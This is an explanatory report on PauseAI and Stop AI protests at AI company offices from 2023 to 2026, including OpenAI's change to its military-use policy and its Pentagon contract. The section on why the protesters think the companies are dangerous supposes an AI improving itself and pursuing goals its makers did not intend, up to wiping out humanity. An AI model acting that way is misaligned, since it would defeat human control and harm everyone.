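# PauseAI and Stop AI protests at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

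## Who the protesters are and what they want

Between 2023 and 2025, two activist groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, protested outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. The protesters believed that these companies, which build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, were trying to build machines more intelligent than people without knowing how to control them, and that this could lead to human extinction. Some of the protests were lawful rallies, one of which included a mock trial. At others, activists blocked doors or went on hunger strike.

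Both groups address their central demand to governments, but Stop AI's organisers protested at company offices because they thought they could hamper the work directly. One of them wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group at the gate could hinder the company and draw public attention to its conduct, but that wider communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware on which AI depends. PauseAI protested at a wider range of places. Its list of protests from May 2023 to February 2024 has fifteen entries, of which four name a company as the venue and several give only a city. Others name Parliament Square in London, the United Nations building in New York and Bletchley Park, where the British government held the first international AI safety summit.

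### The two groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had been reading about AI safety for several years, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and he put his job on hold to campaign. The group took its name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published two months earlier. The institute has since become PauseAI's largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

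PauseAI grew into a federation, and its *About Us* page lists chapters in countries including Germany, Canada, Nigeria and Kenya. The central organisation is a Dutch foundation with an unpaid board. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation to February 2024. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, leads the British chapter. PauseAI US is a separate organisation that cooperates with the others only informally. Its director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on animal welfare before AI.

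PauseAI's membership and budgets are small. In an undated progress report, it claimed more than 2,000 members on its Discord chat server and more than 100 volunteers. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In *AMA*, an online question session about her group's finances, Elmore put salaries at $260,000 a year and other costs at a few tens of thousands. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists a recommended grant of $200,000, a large share of a budget the size Elmore described.

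Stop AI is younger and more local than PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, and a press release from Stop AI (2025) also named Derek Allen as a co-founder. Kirchner had earlier led No AGI, which organised a protest at OpenAI with PauseAI in February 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes No AGI as an informal social media hashtag that grew into Stop AI.

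Reichstadter, a father of two in his forties, was already an experienced protester. In 2022 he spent two weeks on hunger strike in Miami over climate change and 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he met Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over civil disobedience, meaning open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end by people who accept that they will be arrested. PauseAI forbids it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Neither man is still in Stop AI. The group says it removed both in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. By April 2026 five people led Stop AI jointly.

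### A pause or a ban

PauseAI wants a halt to the training of more capable AI models until someone can show that they are safe. The halt would apply to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level at the time, but not to narrow tools such as software that looks for cancer in scans. Its October 2024 proposal set the limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 (PauseAI, 2024). The halt would cover any general-purpose model that had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

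PauseAI thinks individual countries, especially the United States, could and should begin a pause immediately. But it does not expect any country or company to give up its lead for long while others continue, so it wants a treaty. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models. Inspectors could enforce the treaty by tracking AI chips, because only a few companies make them.

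The pause might not be short. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft of such an agreement, proposes restricting the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident of their safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, made a similar proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and thought the halt could last decades.

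Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Stop AI's written proposal uses a stricter definition, a system more intelligent and productive than any one human in every domain, but its measures would also apply to systems that fall far short of either definition. It asks governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4 and to disband any company that exists only to build such models. In its July 2025 press release, the group named OpenAI as a company that must close.

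Stop AI would eventually lower the limit on training to 10¹² calculations, a level it likens to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because Watson's figure is a speed, in calculations per second, whereas the limit is a total. An ordinary modern graphics card can do 10¹² calculations in under a second. Taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly every neural network now in use, including the medical software that PauseAI wants to protect.

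The groups disagree about whether anyone could ever show that a machine more intelligent than people is safe. Stop AI is certain that nobody could, because no experiment can prove that such a system will never come to want something fatal to us. It proposes staffing a new federal AI agency only with people who already hold that view, so that a later discovery could not easily lead to the ban being lifted. PauseAI leaves the question open. It says that if controlling such systems turns out to be impossible, nobody should ever train them, which would make its pause equivalent to Stop AI's ban.

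Since Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, took over the leadership of Stop AI in autumn 2025, the group has talked more about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall thinks people shut down when they are too frightened. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025), he says the group seeks a permanent global ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

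### Lawful protest and lawbreaking

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest agrees to a code of conduct that requires them to stay peaceful, obey the law, cooperate with the police and report anyone who does not. The code also asks for "action over doom", meaning talk of solutions instead of despair. These rules are partly strategic. Elsewhere PauseAI tells members that outsiders often dismiss their worries as crazy, so they must take extra care not to look crazy.

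Stop AI also rejects violence, but its members block entrances and go to jail for it. From October 2024 they blocked entrances at OpenAI, intending to return after each release until a court held them for trial. They planned to plead the necessity defence, which argues that an offence was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. The organiser of the blockade reasoned that if a jury agreed, the group might be free to keep blocking doors.

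Stop AI's proposal contains two theories of how its campaign could succeed. The first comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose research on campaigns against governments suggests that peaceful movements nearly always win once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth studied attempts to topple regimes, and Stop AI applies the finding to its own campaign by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. The group's second theory is that a small number of people could stop AGI "very easily" by barricading offices and data centres often enough. As a precedent it cites Just Stop Oil, a British campaign that blocked roads, and the end of new British oil and gas licences. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, so it is unclear how much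 the roadblocks contributed.

### Why they think the companies are dangerous

Both groups base their argument on the companies' stated goal of building AGI. A system that could do AI research better than the best human researchers could improve its own design, and each improved version might make the next improvement sooner. AI could then pass quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The protesters believe nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and gets rid of humanity in the process. Competition adds to the danger, because a company that stops to check its work falls behind its rivals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has called the situation an arms race in which governments let private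 firms play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

The protesters usually support this case by quoting AI executives, drawing on two documents from 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not stop, and PauseAI adopted the letter's threshold without its time limit. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. They did not estimate the risk or offer to stop any of their work, but protesters outside any of their offices could now ask why he was still developing the technology after signing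 the statement.

Some of the other quotations are weaker. Stop AI's press release quotes Altman as saying that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be some great companies in the meantime. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group's own organiser calls this line Altman's signature joke. He was also unhappy with a claim in the group's October 2024 release that AI experts put the chance of extinction at 14 to 30 percent. He wrote that the two figures came from different surveys, and that the higher one came from a small sample that was probably self-selected.

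### The case against them

Many critics think that AGI is a long way off, and so do some of the protesters. The same organiser wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him, because a machine would have to learn to handle a world far messier than a game board. He still wanted a ban, since he put the long-run risk of extinction above 99%. A reader replied that even among people worried about AI, only a fringe would accept that number, and that it made the group easy to dismiss. The organiser broadly agreed with the reader's advice on the wording.

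Stop AI tells people who doubt that AGI is near that a premature ban would lose little, while a late one would lose everything. But in the same proposal the group accepts the collapse of infrastructure as a justified result of a ban, and whether it is justified depends on how likely and how near the danger is. PauseAI's narrower halt is easier to defend on this ground because it would leave existing tools alone and give up only the benefits of the next models.

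Another objection concerns the protesters' use of executives' warnings as evidence. Researchers who study the present harms of AI, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, have argued since the March 2023 letter that talk of extinction benefits the companies. An executive who warns that his product might end the world also tells investors how powerful it is, and he draws lawmakers' attention away from the workers and artists it already affects. Stop AI and PauseAI can fairly reply that they are not advertising for the industry, since no company gains from a campaign to halt or close it. Émile Torres, one of the best-known critics of the AI safety movement, has even supported Stop AI. But if the critics are right, the executives' warnings are weak evidence because they served the companies' interests. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped to create,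 is a better witness on the size of the danger than Altman. Still, by signing, three chief executives publicly accepted that the danger was real, which gives anyone who might be harmed a reason to ask what they intend to do about it.

### Three kinds of demand

The protesters' demands of those executives varied from one action to the next and fall into three kinds. One is to **stop building**, which covers PauseAI's moratorium, Stop AI's ban and Reichstadter's call in September 2025 for Anthropic to end its part in the race to AGI. This is the hardest of the three for a company to meet, because a company that stopped alone would leave the field to its rivals.

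Some protesters demand that a company **keep a stated promise**. The main example is PauseAI's June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind over the safety pledges that Google had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. Keeping such a promise is far less of a burden than closing a laboratory, and outsiders can at least try to check whether the company has kept it.

Some protesters demand that an executive **speak or meet in public**. They might want him to meet a hunger striker, testify in court, or declare that his company would stop building new frontier models if its rivals did the same, a promise known as a conditional pause. These acts take little time or money, but the public can later hold him to what he said.

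Protesters can make more than one of these demands at once, and a small demand can serve a larger one. PauseAI UK's organiser writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the chapter sometimes pushes for lesser measures partly to build its influence and credibility, citing an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledges. The chapter's main goal remained a global pause.

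## The first protests, in 2023

PauseAI was founded in May 2023 and held its first protests that month. It lists fourteen protests for the year and marks two of them as not officially its own. For three of the fourteen, it gives a technology company as the venue: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

PauseAI's list has no attendance figures. The last column of this table has a number only where a news outlet gave one.

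| Date | Place | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May | Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 |
| 24 May | University College London, outside a talk by Sam Altman (not officially PauseAI's) | about 6 |
| 3 June | United Nations, New York | |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | |
| 16 June | Melbourne | |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | |
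| 13 July | Foreign Office, London | |
| 18 July | Foreign Office, London | |
| 11 August | The Hague | |
| 29 September | San Francisco (not officially PauseAI's) | |
| 21 October | Several cities at once | |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park, during the AI summit | |

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London (UCL), organised the protest at Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross. It ran from 19 to 22 May, and he planned two sessions at the office, two hours at midday on Friday and three hours on Monday evening. On Saturday and Sunday the protesters were to stand outside a conference elsewhere in London for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists already worried about AI, and the organisers hoped to recruit some of them.

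The organisers' first aim was a global moratorium on developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But on its page for the protest, PauseAI (2023) called for a moratorium on AGI development. The GPT-4 limit would have immediately stopped any company from training a more powerful model, while a moratorium on AGI would have let DeepMind continue for as long as it could argue that its models were not AGI. The organisers also wanted to alert the public, put social pressure on Google DeepMind and its competitors, and build a wider movement, perhaps through weekly protests.

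Protesters were to stay on the public pavement so that the police would have no reason to arrest anyone. They would hand out flyers, talk respectfully with DeepMind's staff and perhaps wear costumes. The organisers wanted the tone to be informative and even humorous. Stewart had no time to print placards and was unsure which messages would work, so he asked people to bring their own. The suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first" (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and a question about whether AI would kill us off as we had killed off the Neanderthals. The organisers labelled a call for a global referendum on AI "more controversial".

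They hoped for up to 30 people. Two came, according to articles published in 2025 by the Islington Tribune, a local paper. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* names them as Stewart and Joseph Miller, who now leads PauseAI's British chapter. Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* also describes the first King's Cross demonstration as a two-man event. Neither article gives the day, so more people may have come to the other session.

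Foot added that no other news outlet had covered the protest, which is nearly right. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article, had one sentence about the protesters who had begun picketing DeepMind that week. None of these accounts includes a response from DeepMind to the 2023 protest.

Even less is known about the protest at OpenAI on 20 May. PauseAI's list gives only its date and place, not the turnout or any reply from OpenAI. It was held on a Saturday, when few staff were likely to be at work.

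### Microsoft in Brussels

Three days later, five members of PauseAI protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels against an AI event the company was hosting. Volpicelli (2023), who covered the protest for Politico, described a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

PauseAI (2023) thought Microsoft was in a good position to support a pause because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the protesters addressed their main demand to governments. They expected neither companies nor countries to pause alone, so they asked for an international summit.

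The 10 percent on the placard probably came from a survey that Stewart cited to Kahn the next day, in which 48% of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or other grave threats from advanced AI at 10% or more. In its press release, PauseAI attributed the estimate to half of all AI researchers and mentioned only the end of humanity. It then asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. Engineers can base such an estimate on a long record of flights, but the researchers were guessing about a machine that nobody had built. Their 10% is therefore much less reliable than the comparison suggests, though that uncertainty is hardly reassuring.

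### Altman and the protesters at University College London

On 24 May Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at UCL during a world tour. The queue for the 985-seat hall stretched most of the way down a city block. Kahn saw half a dozen young men beside it with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI, and heard one accuse Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* also reported a handful of protesters.

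Stewart helped to organise this protest too. He told Kahn that his group had no affiliation with PauseAI, which fits PauseAI's own list, but he had been running PauseAI's protest at DeepMind two days earlier, so the separation cannot have meant much in practice. Like PauseAI, the students wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment, and they hoped that a worried public would push politicians into imposing one.

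Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student at the protest, made an argument to The Verge that did not depend on whether Altman could really build AGI. If Altman was exaggerating, Futerman said, he was promoting systems that already did enough known harm to justify stopping them. If he was right, the dangers were far bigger. The second point supports the students' demand better than the first, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left the systems already doing harm in use.

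Stewart told The Verge that Altman came out after his talk and chatted with the protesters for a minute or so. They discussed OpenAI's approach to safety, which was to develop more capable systems and the safeguards for them at the same time. Stewart came away "slightly more worried than I was before", because he did not know what made Altman think this would work.

Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023) has a fuller exchange, taken from The Guardian. A student told Altman to stop trying to build AGI and start making sure AI systems could be safe. If they both thought AGI could be significantly dangerous, the student said, he did not understand why anyone should take the risk. Altman agreed that a race towards AGI was bad, but said that failing to make progress on safety was bad too, and that the only way to make that progress was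 to build stronger systems and learn how they worked. Afterwards he told the reporter that it was good to have these conversations.

This exchange may have happened on another day. Business Insider placed it after a talk to an Oxford University business society, and VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023) describes such a talk at a London hotel on 23 May. Either Altman talked to protesters on both days or Business Insider mixed up the two events. His position was the same in both accounts, so the doubt is more about where he spoke to the protesters than about his answer.

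Inside the hall at UCL, Altman gave more of his reasons, saying that aligning superintelligence was a technically solvable problem and that he felt more confident of this than he had a few years before. He had once expected OpenAI to build a single, extremely capable system, which he considered inherently very dangerous. Now he expected billions of copies of gradually improving tools, and thought superintelligence would emerge partly from the science people did with them. He also wanted the world to treat the very largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material, and had recently co-written a proposal for an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. PauseAI also wants such an agency, but wants training to stop first.

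Altman and the students disagreed about whether anyone can learn to control a more capable system without building it. If Altman is right, a pause until alignment is solved might never end, because it would forbid the research needed to solve it. The students could reply that researchers did not yet understand the models they already had, which left plenty to study at the level of GPT-4. Altman's approach works only if safeguards keep up with capabilities at every step. Nothing in Stewart's account suggests Altman told him what OpenAI would do if the safeguards fell behind.

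OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment, which arrived outside American working hours. Altman's remarks to the protesters are the only company response in these reports on the 2023 protests.

### From companies to governments

In June and July PauseAI took its London protests to Westminster. On 8 June, the day after the British government announced that it would host an AI summit in the autumn, PauseAI called on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to halt AI development before the summit met. Its press release quoted OpenAI's view that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence".

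On 29 June, PauseAI protested outside the Office for AI and asked for a pause in Britain alone. Sunak had just set up a taskforce on AI safety with an initial £100 million and put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth had written in April that the world must slow down the race to "God-like AI". But Sunak had said the taskforce would dramatically speed up Britain's AI capability, and the protesters wanted him to side with Hogarth. Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, reported that the protest took place but gave no turnout.

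Two weeks later the protesters gathered at the Foreign Office with a larger demand, that the United Nations Security Council impose a global pause on the biggest training runs. In its press release for 13 July, PauseAI noted that more than 33,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and that no AI company had complied with it. The protesters thought that competition would also keep national governments from pausing, although on 29 June they had argued that a pause in Britain would make a global one far more likely.

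On 18 July, PauseAI protested at the Foreign Office again while the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, which the British foreign secretary chaired. The Council was unlikely to agree to a pause, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its resolutions and neither had shown any interest in stopping. But any treaty would eventually need both countries, so PauseAI would have faced the same obstacle elsewhere.

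On 11 August, the group also protested in The Hague, where activists gave speeches and handed out flyers, according to Campaign for AI Safety. PauseAI's list shows no company venues after May that year and gives only the city, San Francisco, for the protest on 29 September.

PauseAI then planned an international day of protest for 21 October, which it expected to be by far the largest protest ever for an AI moratorium. Its press release listed eight countries, but Elmore's announcement the day before, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, had six, with seven locations that included San Francisco, London, Melbourne and Ottawa. She wrote that people instinctively understand turning up in person as a way of showing concern. Protests took place that day, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023), but PauseAI's list doesn't give attendance figures.

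For the October protests, PauseAI asked companies to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". It asked executives who had signed statements that AI could kill everyone to say that they would prefer not to build it if that were a viable option. This was a smaller request than a halt, and a company could meet it without falling behind its rivals. Protesters in 2025 demanded a conditional pause, which was similar but required a promise rather than a stated preference.

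Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak, had already said that pausing AI development would be premature and that he did not expect the meeting to produce hard controls. Stewart was still a little encouraged. He said that the British government seemed to be taking the subject seriously compared with others, and that the protesters' job was to say it was not doing enough (Foot, 2023, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*). On 1 November, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park as the summit opened and repeated its request that companies support a pause in principle.

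## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI over military use

PauseAI protested again at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024, with a more specific complaint than the year before. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped a ban on military use from its usage policy, the rules for using ChatGPT and the company's other products.

### The deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it omitted the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. An army still could not use ChatGPT to design a missile, but it could now use it to write code or process supply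 orders, which the old wording appeared to forbid.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) has one line on that day's revision, which mentions clearer and more service-specific guidance but not the military. When The Intercept asked about the change, spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He would not say whether that principle excluded all military use, only that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

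Felix later gave a second reason, that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work. It was already helping the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, create tools to secure open-source software, the freely shared code that much infrastructure depends on. In a statement that Verdict quoted, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

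Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave the fullest explanation on 16 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said OpenAI was working on the software for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build programs that automatically find and repair security flaws. OpenAI had also held early talks with the American government about preventing veteran suicide. She said many people had thought the old policy ruled out such projects because it was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". The bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people would stay. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with the same competition.

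Some experts thought the new wording left room for much more than cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law. Much of what armies do is legal, including developing weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a company could support the command systems around a weapon and still claim not to be involved with weapons.

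The old ban may also have been weaker than it looked. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon. According to TechRadar, several OpenAI employees later revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models that year. The Pentagon had access through Microsoft, which had a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and did not apply the same policy.

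### The protest on 12 February

Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, began planning a general protest at OpenAI about a month and a half ahead, before the company changed its policy. When the Pentagon story broke, she added a demand that OpenAI reverse course. In a post the day after the protest, Elmore called this the "small ask", a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to write about a protest. The "big ask" was, as always, a pause on AI, which she thought was all most onlookers would notice.

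Her co-organiser was Kirchner, then the leader of No AGI. They scheduled the protest for 16:30 to 18:00 on a Monday, when OpenAI's staff would be going home, and planned another in Britain for the same day. VentureBeat reported dozens of protesters in San Francisco, far more than journalists had counted at any company protest in 2023.

The protesters demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients, and that it stop developing AGI. They also pleaded with its engineers to quit their work on advanced AI, but neither VentureBeat nor Elmore mentioned any who did.

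The two organisers already disagreed about whether anyone should ever build AGI, as PauseAI and Stop AI later did. Elmore told VentureBeat that she would be very happy if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military, which she saw as an important boundary. Kirchner preferred whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a human brain in a computer) to AGI, and he thought it would keep human thought at the forefront.

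Kirchner's main worry, which he called the psychological threat, was that people who found meaning in their jobs would lose it if AGI did everything for everyone, even if AI killed no one. The event page by PauseAI (2024) supported this with a line from OpenAI's charter, but misquoted the charter's aim of building systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work as "all". Kirchner's point still holds, since losing most jobs would be bad enough, but the organisers had been careless with a document that would soon cause them more trouble.

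### Limits revised for convenience

PauseAI connected the two demands by arguing that nobody could trust OpenAI's ethical and safety boundaries if the company could revise them "out of convenience". A company that drops one limit to win a new client might drop another when a rival is about to overtake it, so the military ban mattered even to someone who cared only about extinction. OpenAI had set up a Preparedness Team to guard against catastrophic risks from its models, as The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* noted, but the public had only the company's word that it would listen to the team.

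As a second example, Elmore told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did so in November, but he was back in charge within days. She asked what the point of such policies was if they did not stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted, and concluded that the industry needed outside regulation.

But the board example is better evidence than the usage policy. The board was supposed to be able to overrule Altman, and when it tried, it failed. The usage policy was a set of terms for customers, and its changelog lists ten revisions in the three years before January 2024. Nobody should have expected the terms to be permanent, and a company that rewrites them may still take its promises about dangerous models seriously.

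The change was not obviously bad. The old ban covered weapons and warfare, but it also seemed to cover repairing security flaws in public software. A sensible company might want to separate the two, and it would be odd to distrust OpenAI for fixing a badly written rule. The better complaint is that OpenAI removed the limit on its own, without notice, and admitted only afterwards that the limit had been in the way of work it wanted to do. It could do the same to any limit that it alone wrote and enforced. This doesn't show that OpenAI's other limits were weak, but it does show that outsiders could not rely on them, which supports Elmore's case for regulation.

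For a while, the organisers wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the statement of its basic mission. Such a change would have made PauseAI's argument much stronger. Elmore had quoted the charter in an early draft of the press release, and then began calling the usage policy the charter too. The mistake spread to other materials and to things she said aloud. She wrote that she had half convinced herself that OpenAI had crossed a far more serious line than it had.

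When Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours correcting every copy she could find, added a footnote saying an earlier version had been wrong, and told the protesters in their group chat. She could not reach people who had only seen a flyer or a public listing. One protester accused her of misleading people and wanted her to change the theme of the protest further or cancel it. Elmore replied that she had planned the protest before the military story came out, and that changing the usage policy was "a lot less bad" than changing the charter but still worth opposing.

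Another problem with the corrected event page was that it said OpenAI "would be taking the Pentagon as a client" but not what the client wanted. The work, which Makanju had described four weeks earlier, consisted of cybersecurity tools and talks about suicide prevention. Someone who read only the page could easily have assumed that OpenAI was helping to build weapons. The organisers could have described the actual work and argued that only OpenAI's own choice kept it from going further. This would have been less alarming, but it was accurate and proved to be a good prediction.

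Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported a reply from OpenAI to the protest, and Elmore's account the next day mentioned none. OpenAI did not restore the ban or end its work with the Pentagon.

### From cybersecurity to classified networks

In October 2024 OpenAI published a statement on national security, on the same day that the White House released a memorandum on the subject. The company still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. But it said it could do more to help the American government and its allies, and suggested logistics, translation, summarising documents and studying how to reduce civilian harm. It had also drawn up a process for its product policy and national security teams to judge each proposed partnership (OpenAI, 2024).

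OpenAI later signed a contract with Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, that allowed the use of its models for national security. In June 2025 Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's federal partnerships, said she was working on projects with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). By February 2026 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all held Defense Department contracts. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the first to get clearance for classified systems.

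Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon, which wanted AI models to be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that prevented its Claude models from being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Altman had told his staff the evening before that OpenAI was seeking its own deal. He said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines", and within hours of Trump's order it had agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

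OpenAI said it signed mainly because it thought the American military needed strong AI models, since its adversaries were adopting them, and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also said its technology would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions about people automatically.

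The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, are looser than that list. They let the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase defence officials had pressed Anthropic to accept. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

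OpenAI answered that the contract was only one layer of protection. Its models would run in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, so it was confident they could not power a fully autonomous weapon. It would keep its own safety filters in place, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would follow how the department used the system. These restrictions probably do keep OpenAI's models out of a drone's onboard computer, but a model in the cloud can still help people choose targets. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only parts of the contract, so outsiders could not check how the whole fitted together.

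### The backlash in 2026

On the evening of 28 February, people began chalking messages on the pavement outside OpenAI's headquarters. One asked the company not to help the government spy on Americans, and another told it to "show the contract". US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% that day. By Monday, 2 March, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, according to The American Bazaar (2026). More than 900 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

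That Monday, OpenAI announced changes to the agreement. Altman published a long statement that Futurism described as apologetic, and the company released two new clauses that barred the intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

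Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called this "a significant improvement" on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to. Independent analysts and some OpenAI employees wanted outside lawyers to read the full contract and explain it to concerned staff, according to Fortune (2026).

The protest took place the next evening, Tuesday 3 March, as part of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put the crowd at about three dozen, while Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* (2026) counted 50 to 75, so it may have been no bigger than the one in 2024. Protesters carried signs reading "Sam Altman is watching you" and told OpenAI's employees to quit, as protesters had two years earlier. Some staff watched from a second-floor gym. Rachel Zubrin,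 who attended, told Local News Matters (2026) that the contract was "absolutely unforgivable" and that all that was left was to rally people to hold the company accountable.

The protesters had less in common with one another than the crowd Elmore and Kirchner had gathered. They told Platformer they were worried about surveillance, killer robots, billionaires, or the water and electricity that data centres use. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned that AI would kill everybody and said he wanted a broad coalition against it. But most of the people Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude.

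Customers who moved from ChatGPT to Claude punished OpenAI but rewarded Anthropic, another company that PauseAI wants to stop, which is a problem for anyone who hopes such a boycott could lead to a pause. Anthropic was also willing to do military work. According to Platformer, it had recently entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and its chief executive's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them.

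### What OpenAI conceded

The protest on 3 March cannot have caused the changes to the contract, because OpenAI had announced them the day before. Customers, critics and employees had already been putting pressure on the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked memo to his staff that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it cared about "placating employees", and that its safeguards were mostly theatre. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he soon apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. Still, Altman had reason to worry about his staff. Within days Caitlin Kalinowski, who had built up OpenAI's robotics organisation, resigned over the agreement (Marx, 2026).

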